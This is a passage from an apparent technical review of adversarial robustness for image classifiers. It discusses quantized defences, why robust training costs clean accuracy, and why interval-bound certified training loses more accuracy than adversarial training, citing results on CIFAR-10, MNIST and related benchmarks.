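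With PGD training, the network learned the wrong label for 67.4% of the canaries, and the attack restored the original label for 91.1% of those. An ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.8% of correctly classified test images. Jung and Szyller conclude that canaries expose failures that standard tests miss.

The two percentages measure different things. The ordinary attack makes the network's correct answers wrong, whereas the canary attack corrects wrong answers on images chosen because they looked easy to change. A control experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Jung and Szyller matched the canaries with 500 similar training images whose labels they left alone. The network assigned 23.8% of these to the second-ranked class, and PGD restored the correct answer for 99.2% of those misclassified images. High recovery therefore doesn't depend on the canaries and isn't evidence that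 the robust accuracies are too high.

The audit checked CROWN-IBP's certificates and found that no attack restored the original label within a certified radius, as expected if the proofs are valid. The average certified radius was about 2.3/255 for canaries, compared with 11.7/255 for ordinary images.

### Where quantization fits

Most quantized defences look best before anyone adapts the attack to them. The table shows CIFAR-10 results in percent, for perturbations of up to 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031. The ResNet-18 results come from Gupta and Ajanthan, and the other two from studies by Zheng's and Athalye's groups. The first attack is ordinary PGD, except for thermometer encoding, where it is an attack designed by the encoding's inventors.

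| Defence | First attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80 | 30 |
| Soft quantization | 78.01 | 34.43 |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 48.73 | 47.17 |
| Adversarial training with binary weights, ResNet-18 | 41.34 | 40.67 |
| Binary weights, ResNet-18 | 26.98 | 0.00 |

Adversarial training without quantization moves from third place to first. It loses only 1.6 points because its original result did not depend on hiding the gradient.

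Soft quantization's 34.43% and the 35.48% that IBP reached on CNN7 cannot be meaningfully compared, because the networks, training schedules and attacks all differ. PGD training alone has given robust accuracies from 24.05% in Gowal's study to 50.51% in Lin's, both on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. Since the same defence can vary by 26 points between studies, a difference of a few points does not show which defence is better.

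Comparisons within a study are more useful, and quantization does worse in most of them. Under adapted attacks, each quantized defence in the table did worse than plain adversarial training in the same study. Lin's Defensive Quantization did better, but the rounding may not be the reason.

Reducing precision doesn't always hide the gradient or protect the network. Gupta and Ajanthan found that ordinary PGD completely broke their binary ImageNet networks, which keep the first and last layers at full precision. *AERIAL* (2026) studied low-precision networks that classify recordings of brain activity. Attacks transferred in both directions between the full-precision and quantized networks, and worked almost as well as direct attacks.

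Certified training has also produced worse results with quantized networks on CIFAR-10. A CNN7 trained with IBP had higher clean and certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255 than Lechner and colleagues' certifiable integer network had at about half that radius. The gap is large enough to suggest a real disadvantage, although the two studies used different networks.

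## Why does robustness cost clean accuracy?

No single cause explains why robust networks make more mistakes on clean images, but a shortage of training data probably accounts for much of the lost accuracy on standard image datasets. Researchers have also blamed the images themselves, networks that are too small, and flaws in the training methods. If the images force a choice between clean and robust accuracy, no defence can avoid losing accuracy. Otherwise, more data, larger networks or better training should reduce the loss.

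### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang and colleagues built TRADES on a simple identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within ε. The table gives the terms of the identity, in percent, for Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 networks under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
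|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 4.8 | 91.7 | 96.5 |
| PGD images | 12.7 | 41.5 | 54.2 |

PGD training lowered boundary error by 50.2 points and raised clean error by 7.9 points. The identity that robust error equals clean error plus boundary error doesn't explain the rise in clean error, because it holds for every classifier, including one that makes no errors of either kind.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the rise is unavoidable. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two classes alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because the stripes are narrow enough for an attacker to push any input into a neighbouring one. A classifier that always gives the same answer has the lowest possible robust error, 50%, but its clean error is also 50%.

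### Weak but useful features

The best-known argument that the trade-off is unavoidable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their model, the label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- The other d features are independent draws from N(ηy, 1), a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

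Each of the d features is nearly useless alone, because η is small compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1. Averaging the features shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√d. If η = 2/√d, the average is centred two standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

An attacker with ε = 2η can shift every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class. Their average then has mean −ηy, and its sign matches the label only 2.3% of the time. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, η is 0.036 and ε is 0.072. A shift of 0.072 is far too small to flip x₁, which is always −1 or 1.

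The table compares three classifiers for p = 0.95 and η = 2/√d, in percent.

| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Sign of x₁ and the weak features, combined optimally | 99.2 | 9.8 |
| Sign of x₁ only | 95.0 | 95.0 |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this pattern. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

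δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

On clean data, x₁ and the weak features point to different classes for the 5% of inputs where x₁ is wrong. A classifier with only 1% total error can follow x₁ on at most a fifth of these. The attack reverses the weak features on every input, so they now conflict with x₁ on the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right. The classifier cannot tell these inputs from the earlier conflicts, so it again follows x₁ on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs.

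More data wouldn't remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, because it comes from the data distribution itself. Two theoretical results from 2026 support this. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer, a network that learns a new classification task from examples in its input. Outside one special case, adversarial training leaves its clean accuracy a fixed amount below the best possible, even with unlimited data. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses "hard" examples, whose useful feature is weaker than ε, so an attacker can reverse it. Training on more of them raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. If real images behave like this, a minority of them could cause much of the trade-off.

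There is some evidence of weak features in real images. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier on MNIST gives weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while a robust one does not. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. However, these are linear classifiers, and deep networks lose very little clean accuracy on MNIST when trained to be robust.

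### How far apart are real classes?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether classes in real datasets are close enough to force a trade-off. For each image, they found the nearest image with a different label, with distance defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value. If every such distance is more than 2ε, the boxes around images of different classes never overlap.

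| Image set | ε | 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes. In the last two sets, the classes are separate once a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels are removed. On MNIST, the classes remain separate even at the larger usual radius of 0.3.

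Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are separated, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. A CIFAR-10 training image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from any other. An attacker with ε = 0.031 can raise the distance to the image's own class to at most 0.031 and reduce the distance to another class to no lower than 0.181, so the classifier still picks the correct class. On the training images, it would withstand changes of up to about 27/255.

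The measurement shows that the striped example does not describe these image sets. Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the classes in Tsipras's model are not separated, because x₁ sometimes disagrees with the label and the other features, which are normally distributed, can take any value in either class.

But a finite sample from Tsipras's model would easily pass their test. With 3,072 weak features and 50,000 examples, even the closest pair from different classes would probably differ by nearly 4 in some feature, while 2ε is 0.14. Even so, the trade-off would still apply to new inputs. In high dimensions, two different inputs almost always differ a lot in at least one feature, so a large distance between sampled images is weak evidence about the distribution they came from.

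Yang and colleagues' proof assumes that the classifier knows every possible member of each class, and they acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution. They expect close pairs to be too rare to appear in the test sets. But even a separated test image can be hard to classify. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image can be far from both the other classes and the rest of its own class. A new picture of a dog might then be no closer to the dogs in the training set than to the cats.

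Other researchers have calculated the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a given set of images under attack. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) derives this minimum from which boxes overlap. If a dog's box and a cat's box overlap, an attacker can move both images to the same point, where any classifier gets at least one wrong. Yang and colleagues cite earlier calculations that found a minimum error of zero at typical radii. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) found that the minimum rises at larger radii for 200 MNIST images of four digits. By Yang's measurements, the first MNIST training boxes would overlap at about ε = 0.37. Like the distances, these calculations are limited to the sampled images.

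The main argument that a robust classifier can exist for the whole distribution is that people can classify slightly altered images correctly. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that such a classifier can exist only if each class is concentrated in a small part of the space of possible images. The classes must also stay almost separate after each expands by ε. The paper argues that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet should meet the separation condition, because a tiny change to a picture of a dog doesn't make it a picture of a cat.

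Bartoldson's group identified invalid CIFAR-10 images, which show that a perturbation of 8/255 can change the class a person sees. An altered photo of a dog can therefore look like a cat while remaining far from every cat in the dataset. This limits robust accuracy, but it need not lower clean accuracy much, because unaltered photos may rarely be this ambiguous.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue for a much lower limit. The Bayes error is the error that even the best classifier makes because the classes overlap, as in their example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind. Requiring robustness acts like blurring the data over the box of allowed perturbations around each input, which increases the overlap. They estimate that this limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.49%, not far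 above the best result they cite, SABR's 62.84% at 2/255.

That estimate is probably too low. If it held for every training method, as intended, even a perfect verifier could not certify more than 67.49% of images for any network. Yet the record network in Bunzel's catalogue has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, where perturbations can be four times as large as at 2/255. Both figures can be right only if AutoAttack misses adversarial examples for nearly 8% of the test images, which is unlikely for an adversarially trained network.

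### Learning from too few images

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the training set may be too small to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a model in which the input is

x ~ N(yθ, σ²I)

The label y is −1 or 1, θ is an unknown list of d numbers with an average size of about 1, and the noise σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). One training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. For 1% robust error, the number of examples must grow roughly as

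ε²√d

for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Inputs with 100 times as many values therefore need about ten times as many examples. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this requirement applies to every learning method and every kind of network.

A classifier learned from one example uses that example as its weights, which are mostly noise. On a new clean input, the noise largely cancels out because some of it raises the score and some lowers it. An attacker who knows the weights can change every input value in the direction that lowers the score, so the effects add up. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the attacker can't lower the score as much.

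Real networks show a similar pattern. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 that resisted attacks on almost all its training images but had only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

The amount of data needed also depends on the type of input. In a second model, every input value is −1 or 1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each value to −1 or 1 before classifying undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is again enough. This supports the earlier finding that rounding inputs can give real protection on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

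Schmidt's result explains low robust accuracy better than it explains the loss of clean accuracy, because one example is already enough for good clean accuracy in the model. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, shows how training for robustness can increase clean error when data are scarce, even if every label is correct.

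In a small version of their example, the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃. The learner picks the rule with the smallest weights that fits its data. From the single training example (0, 0, 1) with target 1, it learns y = x₃. Suppose x₁ and x₂ average zero and vary independently, with variances of 1 and 10. The mean squared error is then 1, because the rule omits x₁. Adding the correctly labelled example (1, 1, 0), also with target 1, changes the rule to

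y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃

The error rises to 2.75. The new example determines only the sum of the first two weights, and the learner divides that sum equally between them. Half of it goes to x₂, which doesn't affect the target but varies the most.

Unlabelled data can correct this by showing which inputs vary the most. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels extra images, and a second network then trains adversarially on the original and extra images. In the example, this method chooses the rule that fits both training examples and stays closest to y = x₃ on typical inputs. That rule gives x₁ a weight of 10/11 and x₂ a weight of 1/11, and its error is only 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary rule.

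They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under 20-step PGD, in percent.

| Training | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 / 0.8 | 96.4 / 0.3 |
| PGD | 87.3 / 45.8 | 91.8 / 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 / 55.4 | 89.7 / 63.1 |

The extra images raised clean and robust accuracy for both PGD training and TRADES. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary training and PGD training on the same images shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6, and the gap for TRADES shrank from 11.2 to 6.7. The PGD figures without extra images are Mądry's published ones, so differences in set-up could explain part of the improvement for PGD training.

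It is less clear whether enough data would remove the loss completely. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error on CIFAR-10 shrank as they used more of the labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy on very small training sets, especially on MNIST, but reduced it on larger ones. These trends may be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Min and others in which the gap grows and then shrinks to nothing for a weak attacker, but never disappears for a strong one. The record CIFAR-10 network still trails ordinary networks in clean accuracy after training on hundreds of millions of generated images, but these add less information than the same number of new photographs, so this doesn't settle the question.

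### How large must a robust network be?

Mądry's experiments showed that very small networks lack the capacity for PGD training. Theoretical work suggests that much larger ones could be limited too.

Nakkiran argued that robustness conflicts with simplicity more than with accuracy. He constructed a problem for which every linear classifier satisfies

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. If γ were ½, a linear classifier with 1% clean error would have at least 90% robust error, even though a more complex classifier could do well on both.

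*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) allows the decision boundary between two classes to have any shape, and compares the best robust boundary with the one that minimizes clean error. As ε shrinks, the distance between them is at most proportional to ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. The best earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the input dimension. For ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072, that factor is 0.9985, compared with 0.01 for smooth boundaries and 0.1 for boundaries with corners under the new bounds.

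This supports Nakkiran's view, but it doesn't guarantee much for photographs. The constant that multiplies ε typically grows with the number of input values. The result also limits only how far the boundary moves, so many images could still lie between its old and new positions. With finite training data, the proof needs about (1/ε)^(Cd) examples, where d is the number of inputs and C is between 1.5 and 3. Even for ten inputs, with ε = 0.1 and C = 2, that is 10²⁰ examples.

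Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, agree with Yang that separated classes allow a robust classifier, but ask how large a network must be to represent it. To classify N separated training images robustly, about N × d weights are enough, or roughly 154 million for CIFAR-10. To do well on new attacked images, the network may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with d, even if a straight line could separate the classes. If the data have only k underlying dimensions, the requirement grows exponentially with k instead.

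These worst-case results show that some separated data require enormous networks, but they do not establish that photographs do. The steady rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that real images are much easier than the worst case.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect network size to smoothness. They measure smoothness by the function's Lipschitz constant, its largest stretching factor. If a function with p parameters fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

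√(nd / p)

With one parameter per example, this is √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. Keeping it near 1 takes about nd parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with Mądry's MNIST experiments, replacing the number of pixels with an estimated effective dimension of 15 to 150. This gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. The robust accuracy of Mądry's networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, the formula gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times as many as robust networks had in 2021. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, because the theorem concerns training error and smoothness, while the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images.

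The law also depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is then only about n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and rules out almost nothing. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) partly connects these laws to performance on new data. It proves that if a sufficiently smooth function fits noisy training data too closely, its robust loss must be higher on new data than on the training data. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could avoid the problem by ending training before the network fits the noise. Early stopping was also the best simple remedy for robust overfitting.

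Network size alone doesn't seem to be the main limit on CIFAR-10, since Bartoldson et al. beat an earlier record with a smaller network trained on more images.

### What better training could recover

If a network were too small or its training images conflicted, it should also make mistakes on those images. Yang and colleagues found few such mistakes. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with 10-step PGD at ε = 0.031.

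| Training | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | PGD, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00 | 93.81 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 99.84 | 83.51 | 43.51 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93 | 84.46 | 48.58 |

The PGD-trained network also resisted attacks on about 93% of its training images, so almost all of the clean accuracy it lost was on new images. This fits the shortage-of-data explanation best, but it doesn't rule out Tsipras's, because a large network can memorise a finite training set even when no classifier would do well on the whole distribution.

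Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorising. On SVHN, with a training method that combines the losses on clean and attacked images, dropout raised clean accuracy from 92.39% to 95.19% and accuracy under PGD from 51.39% to 55.22%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, so robust training lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points with dropout, compared with 3.5 without it. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by only 1.7 points and slightly lowered its robust accuracy. The large gaps between training and test results suggest robust overfitting, so early stopping might have helped as much.

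They also tested whether the networks were smooth enough by estimating how sharply the output changes near each test image. The estimate was 426 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 26 after PGD training and 13 after TRADES with β = 6. Another method, which penalizes large gradients, reached 29 but had only 80.74% clean and 21.32% robust accuracy, so a smooth network can still be inaccurate. Increasing β from 3 to 6 made the TRADES network smoother but lowered its clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

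Some of the loss in clean accuracy comes from attacking every training image with equal strength, so RAAT uses weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues found that weakening the attacks on images farther from the boundary made the network much less robust. They suggest that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary complicate it without helping the network classify new images.

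The network's last layer may contribute too. In his study of sensitivity, Wang compares the usual final layer, which multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class, with a layer that measures the features' distance from a typical example. In an ImageNet network, the angle between an image's features and the weights for its own class averaged 67°. Changing the features by 10% of their length in the direction of those weights would alter the score by about 25%. In a distance-based layer with a typical angle of 74° and vectors of equal length, a change of the same size would alter the distance by at most about 8%. The more sensitive layer can detect finer differences between classes, but an attacker can exploit the same sensitivity.

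This comparison is only suggestive, because a prediction depends on the gap between class scores, not on the percentage change in one of them. Wang also found that a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with a distance-based layer kept high accuracy under AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD at small radii, while the accuracy of one with the usual layer collapsed. A single gradient-based attack can't show whether the high accuracy comes from real robustness or gradient masking.

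## Why does training with interval bounds cost more clean accuracy than adversarial training?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) reduces clean accuracy more than adversarial training does because its loss penalises loose bounds as well as real vulnerability. Training therefore tightens the bounds by discarding combinations of features that would help classify clean images, even when no attack could exploit them.

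With 0.1 added to its output, the copying network always has a score of 0.1, so its cross-entropy loss under adversarial training is 0.64. IBP uses its lower bound of −0.1 instead, which raises the loss to 0.74. The extra 0.10 comes entirely from the looseness of the bound.

### How the penalty grows with depth

Suppose each layer turns two numbers, a and b, into a + b and a − b. Two such layers give 2a and 2b, so if each input can change by up to ε, each output can change by up to 2ε. IBP doesn't account for the cancellation, so its bound is 4ε. Each further pair of layers doubles the true half-width but quadruples IBP's.

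| Layers | True half-width | IBP's half-width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2ε | 4ε | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4ε | 16ε | 1/4 |
| 6 | 8ε | 64ε | 1/8 |

Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though extra layers should make training images easier to fit. Widening the seven-layer network kept raising the share, but by less each time.

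### What tight bounds rule out

The ratio in the table is the tightness of the bounds. A tightness of 1 requires all paths from a given input to a given output to have the same sign, which restricts the functions that the network can compute. For example, if one hidden unit connects two inputs to two outputs, the effect of each input on each output through that unit is the product of two weights. The product of these four effects contains every weight twice, so it is positive, and an even number of the effects must be negative. If the bounds are exact, the total effects have the same signs as the effects through each unit, so an even number of them must also be negative.

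The outputs a + b and a − b have one negative effect among four, so they break the rule. If a brighter first pixel raises both the "dog" and "cat" scores, and a brighter second pixel raises the "dog" score, then the second pixel must raise the "cat" score too. The network could avoid this constraint by setting some weights to zero, but each hidden unit would then combine fewer inputs or affect fewer outputs. When ten inputs are all connected to ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

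The table shows tightness and accuracy (in percent) for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT trains with linear bounds instead of IBP, and IBP-R adds a weak IBP penalty to adversarial training. The accuracies for both methods come from earlier papers.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Tightness, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
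| PGD | 81.2 | | 0.001 | 69.3 | | 0.007 |
| COLT | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.009 | 51.7 | 26.7 | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.033 | 51.4 | 27.9 | 0.124 |
| SABR | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.182 | 48.2 | 31.2 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.803 | 42.2 | 31.0 | 0.977 |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. The two tightest networks have the lowest certified accuracy at 2/255 but the highest at 8/255.

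These methods differ in more than tightness, so a fairer test is to vary one setting of a single method. When Mao and colleagues shrank the box in SABR at 2/255, both clean and certified accuracy rose as tightness fell, until tightness dropped below 0.5. Much of the tightness that IBP produces at this radius is therefore unnecessary even for certification.

### Measurements on well-tuned networks

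*CTBENCH* repeats the comparison on the larger CNN7 network with better tuning. Mao and colleagues found that at the smaller radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy always rose as tightness fell, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. This pattern no longer held at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where tightness was much higher and networks with similar tightness could differ a lot in certified accuracy.

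They also estimated how many units switch on or off within the box around an image. Testing 50 random points in each box gives a lower bound, because other points might switch more units, and IBP gives an upper bound. The table lists the CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 in order of clean accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | Certified by IBP alone | Certified by complete verifier | Units that switch |
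|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 55.99 | 0.97 to 1.26 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 49.92 | 57.11 | 1.16 to 1.69 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 28.22 | 61.27 | 1.00 to 1.68 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 0.72 | 64.21 | 1.32 to 2.64 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 63.61 | 1.37 to 2.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 64.41 | 1.53 to 3.42 |

IBP loses much of its clean accuracy here because it trains networks to be easy to certify with intervals. MTL-IBP has 11 points more clean accuracy and is also more robust, but intervals alone certify almost none of its images. The more accurate networks also tend to have more units that switch between active and inactive. A ReLU network is linear wherever no unit switches, so a network with fewer switches can bend its decision boundary less near an image.

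Inactive units are a less convincing cause, though Shi and colleagues argued that IBP limits what a network can learn by switching too many units off. On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer units active than IBP did, yet both had higher clean and certified accuracy. These two methods kept more units active at 0.3 than at 0.1, while IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also kept more units active at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods did. Switching units off may therefore reduce accuracy only when the task needs those units, as CIFAR-10 at 8/255 probably does.

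### The paradox of certified training

Tighter bounds often train worse networks than looser ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if looseness were the problem. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared IBP with four tighter kinds of bound, using each for both training and certification. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The precision score reflects how much each kind of bound can certify on one ordinary MNIST network, and a higher score means a tighter bound.

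| Bounds | Precision score | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP, without the move to IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network, so the best possible network for hBox is at least as good as the best for IBP. If training with hBox still gives worse results, the cause must be that training doesn't reach that best network, rather than the bounds themselves.

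Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the loss. One is that some tight bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. To compute a lower bound on y, CROWN replaces the ReLU with one of two straight lines, depending on the sign of w. The bound is 1 when w is just below 0 and about 0 when w is just above. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1 and its slope is 1, so a gradient step to raise the bound will increase w. Lowering w to just below 0 would have raised the bound to 1, but the gradient contains no information about the jump.

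The other property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the first layer's weights. IBP's bound is piecewise linear, while CROWN's and DeepZ's are ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case for a network with three affine layers of 100 units. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

Comparing five kinds of bound can't separate these causes, so the group also loosened IBP on purpose. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which kept the bounds continuous. Others widened them by less, but by an amount that jumped as the interval moved. At one setting on MNIST, the continuous version reached 45.4% certified accuracy, a tighter version with occasional jumps reached 73.8%, and one with jumps 100 times as frequent reached 20.1%. The first and last results varied widely between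 runs, but together the three suggest that training can tolerate some discontinuity if the bounds are tighter. None of the group's attempts to repair the tight bounds beat IBP, because improving one property usually harmed another.

### Testing the explanation by smoothing the loss

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. The paper proves that the averaged loss has no jumps if the original doesn't grow too fast. In the example above, averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the slope at w = 0.1 from 1 to about −1.6, so training would now raise w, as it should. Too much noise makes the loss too flat to train on.

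Their first method, PGPE, estimates the smoothed gradient by comparing losses at pairs of randomly altered weights. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for a very small network, always checked with the same complete verifier. (Balauca and colleagues call CROWN by its other name, DeepPoly.)

| Test | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
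| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in all four tests, reversing the ranking. This supports the explanation, though at the larger radii CROWN leads by less than half a point and neither smoothed network matches ordinary IBP. The comparison may also be unfair to IBP, because the smoothed runs started from a PGD-trained network, where interval bounds are typically far too wide, while the ordinary runs started from weights chosen to suit IBP.

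PGPE took more than a week on eight processors in some experiments, so Balauca and colleagues used RGS, which needs less computation, for larger networks. RGS averages the gradients at a few altered sets of weights. None of these gradients includes a jump, so their average doesn't either. In the example, RGS would give a slope of about 0.84 and still push w the wrong way. Gains from RGS are therefore weak evidence that jumps were the problem. The RGS results for a five-layer CIFAR-10 network follow, with clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in percent.

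| Training | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92 / 45.36 | 41.05 / 29.12 |
| CROWN, ordinary | 65.43 / 53.16 | |
| CROWN with RGS | 67.88 / 54.91 | 40.10 / 25.25 |
| CROWN with RGS, started from IBP's weights | | 41.66 / 29.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 67.03 / 53.81 | 44.53 / 29.62 |

At 2/255, CROWN beats IBP by 10.5 points of clean accuracy and 7.8 points of certified accuracy without smoothing. Jovanović and colleagues demonstrated the paradox only at large radii, and on this network it disappears at a small one. Tighter bounds also recover most of the clean accuracy that MTL-IBP recovers by giving the IBP loss less weight, which supports the idea that loose bounds cause the drop in clean accuracy.

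At 8/255, CROWN with smoothing does worse than IBP unless it starts from IBP's weights, and then it barely improves on them. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that discontinuity and sensitivity may not be the only causes. They suspect that large boxes leave so many units unstable that a network needs IBP's heavy restrictions to be certifiable. Nobody knows whether CROWN's advantage at 2/255 would hold on CNN7, because training that network with CROWN takes too much computation.

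### What interval analysis can certify in principle

Accurate networks with good interval certificates exist, so a lack of them does not explain the lost clean accuracy. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function with IBP bounds within that error of the function's true range on every box in the set. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a broad class of other activation functions. Neither theorem guarantees that such a network is small or that training can find it.

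The same three researchers later proved two negative results in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021). One is that no ReLU network of any size or shape can classify a particular set of three points on a line with complete interval certificates. For the certificates to be complete, IBP must certify every interval strictly inside a region around each point, however close the interval comes to the region's edge. The regions of neighbouring points touch, so the network must be certifiable right up to where the label changes.

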